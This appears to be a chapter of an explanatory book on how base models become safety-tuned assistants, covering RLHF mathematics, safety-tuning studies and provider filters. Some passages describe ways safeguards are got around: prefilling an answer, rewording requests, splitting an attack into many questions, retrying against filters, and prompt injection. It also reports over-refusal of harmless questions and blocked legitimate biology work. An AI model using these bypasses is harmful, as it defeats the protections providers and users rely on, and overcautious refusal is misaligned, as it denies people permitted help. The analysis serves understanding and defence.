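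The EU's highest court has yet to rule in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, but its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that he thought the text and data mining exception generally permits training if the developer had lawful access to the works and the rights holders hadn't opted out. But he also thought a provider could be liable if its chatbot recognisably reused the wording of news articles and the provider hadn't taken credible and effective measures against this, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*.

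That case concerns articles that Gemini looked up online, so it may not settle whether memorised text is a copy. Still, a provider of raw completions would struggle to meet such a standard without filtering the output. The opinion isn't binding, though the court usually follows its advisers. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, Landauro and Foo (2026) expect a ruling in the coming months.

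### Personal data

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts. Data protection law does cover facts about an identifiable person, so repeating even one correct phone number can be a legal problem.

Short strings are also easier to extract. At a probability of 0.90 per token, a ten-token string has an extraction probability of about 0.35, compared with 0.005 for a 50-token string. The usual 50-token test would miss a leaked phone number in otherwise new text. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone who obtains a number can often check it by other means. One success in many attempts may therefore be enough to do harm.

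Information can be sensitive even if it was already public. Carlini and colleagues recovered one person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2. That person had shared them as contact details for a software project. The researchers consider it a breach of privacy if a chatbot gives those details to a stranger in an unrelated conversation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data, and Wei and colleagues note that some American laws, including California's, grant similar rights. These rights are much harder to apply to a model than to a database. A company can search a database for a name and delete the entry, but it can't look up a person in a model's billions of parameters, and it may not know which prompts would reveal the person's details.

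Correction is difficult too, because models also invent details. Nasr and colleagues could confirm the personal information in 85.8% of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain it. The rest may have been invented or may have come from pages outside the researchers' collection. A person might therefore ask for a correction to something that no document ever contained.

A company can train an assistant not to give out someone's address, but the extraction studies suggest that the address would probably still be in the parameters. The copyright rulings don't settle whether such training would satisfy a request for erasure. With a base model, the company couldn't even say it had trained the model to refuse.

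Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicate and sensitive text before pretraining. Removing duplicates helps only somewhat. Nasr and colleagues still recovered large amounts of text from Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the leading models didn't use it because it slowed training and usually made models less accurate.

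## How instruction tuning turns a completion model into an assistant

An assistant still predicts the next token, but its developers have trained it further to change which continuations are likely. This training makes it answer a quiz question, stop when the answer is complete, and refuse to write malware or give out a stranger's address. The main stages are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and both rely on the chat template.

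### Marking who is speaking

As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, software uses a chat template to join a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, into one sequence of tokens, often with special control tokens at the message boundaries.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a template called harmony. In a worked example from OpenAI, the user asks "What is 2 + 2?" The input begins with a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that ends the heading, the question, and a marker that closes the message. The input ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", so an assistant's message is by far the most likely continuation. The model writes a line of reasoning, labeled so that software can hide it, then the answer, and then a token that means it has finished. The software stops generating when that token appears.

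Hugging Face calls the text that opens the assistant's turn a generation prompt. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. A developer can also add the first few words of the answer after the generation prompt, which is called a prefill, and the model will continue from there. This is useful when the answer has to follow a fixed data format.

The markers work because the model was trained on them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with a pair of markers around each user message and Zephyr-7B with a label for each speaker. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without the harmony format. Adding a template to a base model therefore does little unless the model's pretraining included the template's markers, as Qwen3.5-9B-Base's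 did.

### Training on good answers

Supervised tuning shows the model conversations in this format and continues the next-token training, with one change to the loss:

loss = −Σ δᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here δᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to the assistant's answer and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the user's question as input, but training penalizes it only for badly predicting the answer's tokens, including the token that ends the turn. Because every answer in the tuning data ends with that token, the model learns to stop once it has answered, which a base model rarely does.

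*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI instruction-tuned GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and judge the model's answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

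The team trained the model on the data 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but people's ratings of its own answers kept improving. How well a model predicts one contractor's exact words is evidently a poor measure of how good its own answers are.

### Turning preferences into a score

Demonstrations give the model examples of good answers, but they don't show it which of its own answers are bad. To teach it this, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

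Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 1 means about 73%, and a difference of 4 means about 98%. Since only the difference affects the prediction, the team could shift the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

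A reward model can't be much more consistent than the people whose judgements it learns. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on judgements from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, and the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The "human preferences" used in training were those of a few dozen people following OpenAI's written instructions.

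### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model to score higher. Left alone, this process would find answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they already had. Write π₀ for the earlier, supervised model and π for the one in training. The aim is to maximise the average, over the new model's answers, of:

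r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. It is zero if they give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives:

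r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Apart from r(y) and the logarithm, everything in this equation is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) therefore gives:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and adds that the solution is unique. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

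The best policy is therefore the earlier model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier model responds to some harmful request with a harmful continuation 40% of the time, a refusal 1% of the time and other text 59% of the time. The rewards are −2, +2 and 0. At β = 1, the three weights are:

- Harmful: 0.40 × e⁻² ≈ 0.054
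- Refusal: 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074
- Other text: 0.59 × e⁰ = 0.59

They add up to 0.718, so the harmful share is 0.054 / 0.718, or about 7.5%. A lower β reduces the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

| Continuation | Earlier model | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | −2 | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.0004% |
| Refusal | 1% | +2 | 10.3% | 47.8% | 98.1% |
| Other text | 59% | 0 | 82.2% | 51.6% | 1.9% |

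Refusals reach only 10.3% at β = 1, even though they earn the highest reward, because they were so rare in the earlier model that the penalty for always refusing exceeds the reward. A model that always refused would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6, for a net result of −2.6. Leaving the model unchanged gives −0.78, and the best policy gives −0.33.

The harmful continuation becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. At β = 0.5, someone who sent the same request 100 times would have about a 47% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Rewording the prompt also changes the earlier model's probabilities. If a new wording led that model to a harmful continuation 90% of the time and to a refusal only 0.01% of the time, the tuned model would give a harmful continuation about 13.5% of the time with the same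 rewards and β = 0.5.

Real training only approximates this solution. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can't adjust its answers to each prompt independently, and the reward model may score answers inaccurately when a request is unlike any in its training data. Still, the formula explains a lot about how tuned models behave, including why they can lose some of the base model's variety and calibration.

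### InstructGPT

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and they were the turning point from selling raw models to selling tuned ones. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt 71% of the time.

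The test may have been biased, since most of the prompts came from customers already using early InstructGPT models. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

The tuned models also followed instructions in areas that the training barely covered. More than 96% of the data was in English. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

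The clearest gain in truthfulness was in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, although the results section calls the gains "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on this test than GPT-3 of the same size.

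The toxicity results were weaker. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. These results fit a model that had learned to follow instructions. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the models' greatest limitation may be that they tend to follow harmful instructions.

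Tuning also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". They reversed much of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the supervised model, worked less well.

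Instruction tuning also took little computing compared with pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A company that has already trained a base model therefore saves almost no computing by selling it untuned.

### How few safety examples are enough

InstructGPT followed harmful instructions partly because nobody had trained it to do otherwise. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much extra data it takes to change that. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The harmful requests in these examples came from attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written for Ganguli and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of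 which were refusals.

Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. The harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data, were enough to lower them substantially. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On one of them, the score was 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. Llama 13B and another open model, Falcon 7B, showed similar patterns.

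Too many safety examples, however, made the model treat harmless questions as unsafe. The researchers also asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them this way. It had apparently learned to react to words like "kill" more than to what the person wanted.

The refusals could be too narrow as well as too broad. Models that had learned to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied more often when the same request was phrased as an instruction, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Training on examples of refused instructions worked better. A model that disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion would still write an argument for the claim on request.

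These were small tests of direct requests, and Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to get past the training. But a few hundred examples produced most of the improvement in safety. The result weakens one possible excuse for releasing an instruction-tuned model without safety training, which is that the training is expensive or ruins the model.

### From refusals to safe completions

Weeds are an easy case because the request is clearly harmless. Many requests in chemistry, biology and computer security could come from either a professional or a criminal, and a model that can only comply or refuse will often make the wrong choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model gave full specifications when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a fireworks compound from a distance, but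 refused when the request for the same information began "Tell me how to light". It had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, and the change in wording changed its judgement.

For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. In the supervised stage, the examples show three kinds of response: a full answer if the request is harmless, general guidance without operational detail if the subject is restricted, and a polite refusal with alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how helpful an answer is (h) and another scores how well it keeps to the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

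reward = h × s

OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores, so no amount of helpfulness could make up for a serious violation. In an invented example, a detailed harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the refusal with alternatives scores highest. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the harmful answer would have scored 0.9, close to the bare refusal's 1.1.

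Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training, testing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on other requests. On malicious requests, safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale scores refusals, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

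The human evaluation is better evidence because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third.

The remaining mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so training method alone may not explain the gap, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

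OpenAI still organises its safety tests around this idea. The main measure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break the safety policies. OpenAI runs these tests without its external safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. It also checks how often the model refuses legitimate requests, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures.

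Whether an assistant answers or declines now depends on the user as well as the request. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits to people who may be under 18 and to be more cautious with users its systems flag as high-risk.

### What the base model could already do

A few thousand examples would be very little data for teaching a model what instructions mean. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested whether models already learn this in pretraining. They tuned four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on examples that contained the marker for the assistant's turn and an answer, but no question.

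Models trained on answers alone, without the matching instructions, still followed instructions. Human evaluators found 90% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B acceptable, and 84% of those from the 2-billion-parameter version. Models trained on instruction-answer pairs were slightly better. When a request had several separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after training on pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the larger Gemma model trained on answers alone beat its conventionally trained counterpart about 40% of the time.

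The same was true of refusals. An and colleagues took refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data, removed the harmful requests, and added 100 to 500 of the refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers. The tuned models then refused harmful requests at close to the rate of models trained on full request-and-response pairs, without a comparable rise in wrong refusals. They had learned that an assistant declines certain requests, which they could apparently already recognise.

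The experiment only partly removes the question. An answer that begins by offering to plan a three-day trip to Paris reveals what the user asked for, and the refusals spelled out the policy behind them. The base models were also recent enough to have seen chatbot text or instruction data in pretraining. But the tuning didn't add general knowledge, since the untuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9% on six standard tests, compared with 56.2% after conventional tuning on one popular dataset.

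This fits the formula for reinforcement learning, in which training can only reweight answers the earlier model might already have given. It applies less well to the long tasks modern assistants perform. A base model may be so unlikely to produce hundreds of correct steps in a row that calling this an existing ability would mean little, and none of An's tests included such tasks.

### Where the base model shows through

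If tuning reweights what is already there, some of the base model's tendencies should remain afterward. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B respond to harmful requests and measured the divergence between the tuned and base versions at each token of the answer. It was about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 by the twentieth token. At the start, then, the tuned model gave its chosen tokens about six times the probability that the base model did (e¹·⁸ ≈ 6.0), but by the twentieth token the ratio was only about 1.6.

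The researchers attribute this to training, which corrects the first tokens of an answer most strongly because they influence everything after them, and corrects later tokens less. They also list the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did. Most were line breaks, punctuation and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

Part of the decline has a less worrying explanation. An answer's opening words make the rest easier for any good model to predict, so the two models would tend to agree later on even if the safety training had worked perfectly. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary requests. Either way, the safety of an answer depends heavily on its first few words. If an answer starts badly, the tuned model differs less from the base model in what it writes next, so it is less likely to change course.

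That also makes refusals easy to damage by accident. A typical set of harmless training examples consists of requests followed by helpful answers. Each one makes a compliant opening a little more likely, and nothing in the data keeps refusals in place. Bach and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat for a single pass on a public set of ordinary instructions, then gave it harmful requests. It scored 21.4 on their measure of unsafe behaviour, while two versions with extra safety training scored 4.4 after the same treatment. (They call the measure a "rejection rate" but treat lower numbers as better, so it presumably counts failures to reject.)

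The loss of safety training can also depend on formatting. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies models trained on other models' outputs, which can weaken their safety training. The researchers removed parts of the chat template one at a time. The format substantially changed the size of the safety loss, but no single marker accounted for all of it. A developer who tests a model's refusals only in the official template may therefore miss how it behaves without one.

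Better training can reduce these weaknesses, as the extra safety training for Llama 2 did, but it may introduce others. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse requests. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components in the network, preserved the model's general ability, and allowed small, targeted corrections. No method achieved all three, and the researchers advise against treating such training as a solved defence where security is critical.

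## Filters and restrictions around the model

Refusal training leaves gaps, so companies also put checks around the model. They could put most of these checks around a base model too, and OpenAI did something similar when it first sold GPT-3. Since then, hosted services have added more checks and removed much of the freedom raw completions gave developers.

### One request, from account to enforcement

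A pupil might ask a study app that runs on a hosted model how viruses copy themselves. The app's developer needed an account before the app could send any questions. OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations in April 2025. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) called it simpler than Microsoft's system and pointed out that it verifies the organisation, not each user. Such a check can keep out a customer the company has already banned, but it gives the company no information about the pupil.

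Account checks can also determine which model a customer gets. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available on 9 November 2026. It offered the same capabilities under the name Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes.

Next, a separate model called a moderation classifier reads the prompt and scores how likely it is to break a policy. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's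 reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy.

These filters have broadened as the models have become more capable. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes a narrow set aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of the biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, including questions about virology and drug design. It advises against using these models for professional biology research. Their filters might well block a virologist's question, but the pupil's is probably too basic to trigger them.

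The software then combines the question with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The study app's system prompt might tell the model to help only with schoolwork. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises that even one sentence giving the model a role makes a difference. Unlike a filter, though, a system prompt doesn't catch anything. It works because the model was trained to follow such instructions, and a base model would treat it only as the opening of a document. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers found a prompted model no harder to attack than a plain one.

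The model itself may also decline the request. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, although developers see both in the same part of the response. A base model's refusals would come only from pretraining and would be unreliable.

Another classifier checks the answer. It can catch harm that no one asked for, such as GPT-3's reply to Nabla's mock patient. That prompt was a cry for help, so a prompt filter would have had no reason to block it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the text already received. If the app displays text as the model writes it, the pupil may have read some of it by then. Holding the text back until the check is complete avoids this but makes the user wait. OpenAI imposes that delay for some requests about biology or cybersecurity, according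 to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

OpenAI also lets developers do some of the filtering. They can request moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer, but OpenAI notes that the model still generates its answer as usual, so the developer has to decide whether to show it. OpenAI warns in *Moderation* that even a refusal can trigger a flag, presumably because a refusal to explain a weapon still mentions the weapon.

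Logging lets a company detect and act on patterns that a single request doesn't reveal. Someone planning an attack can split it into twenty harmless-looking questions, and the company can recognize the plan only from a record of all twenty. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and customers can't opt out without its express permission.

A provider can act against one person only if it can tell a developer's users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. If OpenAI is highly confident that a violation occurred, it can block that user's identifier from all further GPT-5 requests, and it currently has no way to lift such a block, according to its *Safety checks*. For suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only that user if the developer sends identifiers,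 or the whole organisation if it doesn't, which gives developers a strong reason to send them. Anthropic added a similar system of user profiles in October 2026.

These measures also depend on the developer. OpenAI tells developers that blocking a user achieves little if that person can open a new account in the same app.

### Whether a filter could make a base model safe

A classifier scores each text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it blocks a text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful.

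A common summary of the trade-off is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about equal to the share of harmful texts in the test for one that guesses at random. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* reports that an early version of its moderation model rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content after the team added 69,000 synthetic training examples. OpenAI has improved the model since, but these figures show that a filter can let through a lot of harmful text.

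Precision also depends on how much harmful text reaches the filter. Let h be the share of a model's replies that are harmful, c the share of harmful replies that the filter catches, and w the share of harmless replies that it wrongly blocks. Out of N replies:

harmful replies that get through = N × h × (1 − c)

share of blocks that are mistakes = w(1 − h) / (w(1 − h) + c × h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service runs a million replies through a filter that catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The base model's replies are harmful 2% of the time, and tuning cuts this to 0.02%.

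| Out of a million replies | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before filtering | 20,000 | 200 |
| Harmful and blocked | 19,000 | 190 |
| Harmful but let through | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless but blocked | 9,800 | 9,998 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 34% | 98% |

With the filter alone, 1,000 harmful replies reach users, compared with 200 with tuning alone and 10 with both. Without tuning, the filter would have to catch 99.95% of the base model's harmful replies to let only 10 through.

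If a company added a second filter with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 50 harmful replies would get through. A third would cut that to two or three, but the three together would wrongly block about 29,100 harmless replies. In practice, more harmful replies would get through than this, because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same ones.

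The comparison assumes that the filter works equally well on both models, which it probably wouldn't. Much of a base model's harmful output is crude abuse, which is easy to spot. The harmful replies that a tuned model still gives are likely to be subtler, or to be ones that users worked hard to get. If the filter caught only half of the tuned model's harmful replies, 100 would get through, still a tenth of the base model's figure. But a classifier trained on conversations may do worse on a base model's output, which can switch from a forum post to a script halfway through.

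Prompt classifiers would have more trouble detecting misuse of a base model than of an assistant. A person who asks an assistant for a phishing email has to describe what they want, at least roughly. With a base model, the same person can type the first two lines of a bank's security notice and let the model finish it. That prompt contains no request and looks exactly like the start of a real notice.

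The calculation also treats replies as a random sample, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt draws a harmful reply from the base model and each reply has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one does. If the company closed the account at the fifth block, the chance of a harmful reply getting through before then would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

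Making attackers pay for blocked requests helps much less. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that its API refused before producing any output. In September it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories (biology, competing models and reasoning extraction) to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. But Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so 1,000 refused prompts of 500 tokens each would cost an attacker $2.

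The billing rules do give some evidence of how often the filters block legitimate requests. Anthropic chose those three categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it still doesn't charge for early refusals over cyber harm. It warns Fable users who work on cybersecurity to expect frequent blocks, as we would expect from the tuned column of the table for a subject where most of the people asking are legitimate. Biology is an odd inclusion among the categories with few false positives, since Anthropic steers biologists away from the same models. Perhaps Anthropic counts a block on a legitimate virology question as correct because the filter is supposed to cover the whole subject.

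Anthropic reduces the effect of wrongly blocking requests by sending many blocked requests to another model. In its own apps, biology questions blocked on Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, questions about attack techniques go to Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. API developers have to turn this on. A company could protect a base model in the same way, but every customer whose request was blocked would then get a reply from an assistant, and might reasonably ask why the company didn't offer the assistant in the first place.

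Filters of this kind also don't make a base model useful. Anthropic's categories concern what a reply could help someone do, so they aren't designed to catch an invented citation, a wrong diagnosis or a list of further quiz questions. Filtering can make a hosted base model tolerable for a small number of identified customers who know what they are buying and would lose their accounts for misuse. For the general public, it would let through too much harm and do almost nothing to make the model more reliable.

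### GPT-3's interface and its end

OpenAI at first controlled GPT-3 mostly by restricting who could use the model and for what. When the API opened in June 2020, developers had to join a waiting list, and they needed a further review before they could offer a GPT-3 application to the public. OpenAI also supplied a content filter that classified completions as safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

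The text-adventure game AI Dungeon showed how hard it was to restrict what users generated with a model. In spring 2021, OpenAI found that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children, and pressed Latitude, the company behind the game, to stop them. Latitude added a filter, but it also flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Players were angry about the false alarms and about the prospect of staff reading the private stories it flagged.

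Reviewing the application beforehand couldn't have prevented this, because a fantasy game is an acceptable use of a completion model and the trouble came from what individual players typed. OpenAI's customer was Latitude, and only Latitude could deal with the players directly. Safety identifiers and user profiles address the same problem, but they came years later.

In July 2023, OpenAI labelled the Completions API "legacy" without citing this kind of misuse. It wrote that structured prompts often gave better results than free text, and that the chat interface, then about four months old, already accounted for 97% of GPT use on its API. It also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. Its only security argument concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing, such as a web page. A chat format lets software mark which text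 comes from the user and which from the developer, while a free-text prompt runs them together.

By mid-2023, at most 3% of GPT use on the API went through the older interfaces, and some of that must have gone to instruction-tuned models, so demand for raw completions was evidently small. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced the four original GPT-3 base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) with two, babbage-002 and davinci-002.

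On 26 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down those two models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the instruction-tuned model on the same interface. It described the models in the notice as older and declining in use. As replacements it recommended GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.4 mini, which are both assistants, and it offered no newer base model. It planned to shut down customers' fine-tuned versions later, on 23 October 2026.

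OpenAI almost certainly shut down the two base models on 28 September 2026, as scheduled. *OpenAI API models*, a community-edited tracker on endoflife.date, lists support for both as having ended that day. That date may come from OpenAI's schedule, but by mid-November OpenAI had also removed both from its list of models awaiting shutdown. A few customers might still have access, since OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

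Some developers were unhappy with the wider retirement of models. One, posting under OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026, called the list of models to be retired unprecedented and unclear. The list included gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version that this name pointed to, so customers couldn't tell whether their model would be retired.

### Less control for developers

Early chat interfaces kept some features of completion models, and Anthropic has since removed several of them from Claude. Claude was always a tuned assistant, but its first interface, Text Completions, accepted free text. Developers wrote the whole conversation as one string, labeling each turn "Human:" or "Assistant:" and putting any general instructions above the first label. Anthropic then replaced this interface with the Messages API, which takes a list of messages with roles and a separate system prompt. In August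 2026, it removed Text Completions from its Python library.

The Messages API still allowed prefill, so developers could write the start of Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend this. Anthropic said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" results in some cases. Starting the answer with an opening brace made the model produce JSON, a data format that programs can read, without any introduction. Starting it with a character's name in square brackets helped the model stay in role.

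Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and mentioned, without giving a reason, that the model did not support prefill. Later models don't either, and they return an error if a request ends with a partial answer. Anthropic explains elsewhere that its models now follow instructions well enough to make prefill unnecessary for most uses. It recommends a feature called structured outputs for fixed formats, and plain instructions for skipping the introduction. To resume an interrupted answer, developers can quote its last words in a new user message and ask Claude to continue.

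Anthropic also acknowledges that people used prefill to get around unnecessary refusals, and says newer models refuse more appropriately. The change surely has a safety benefit too, though Anthropic doesn't give safety as a reason for it. Safety training affects the first words of an answer most, and prefill let the user write those words. A user who started Claude's answer with "Certainly, the first step is" skipped the point where the model was most likely to refuse.

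The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had given no deprecation period and that rewriting prefills scattered across a large program was slow. This is a little unfair, because older Claude models still accepted prefill, so existing programs broke only when their owners switched to a new model. ProAndMax was also promoting his own tool, which turns the prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with those exact words. The model will usually follow such an instruction, but a prefill guaranteed that the answer began with them.

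The change also affected people who had never used prefill on purpose. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. One session used 130 credits before crashing and produced nothing useful. The user suspected that Antigravity was sometimes sending a conversation that ended with the assistant's message.

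Developers have lost other controls as well. Since Claude Opus 4.7, they have been unable to change the temperature or nucleus-sampling threshold on Anthropic's main models, although these settings mattered a lot for raw completions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that developers can no longer force the model to use a tool and can't turn off its reasoning. Most customers will hardly notice, but someone who wants to explore the range of things a model might write can no longer do so by raising the temperature.

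### Keeping rivals from copying the model

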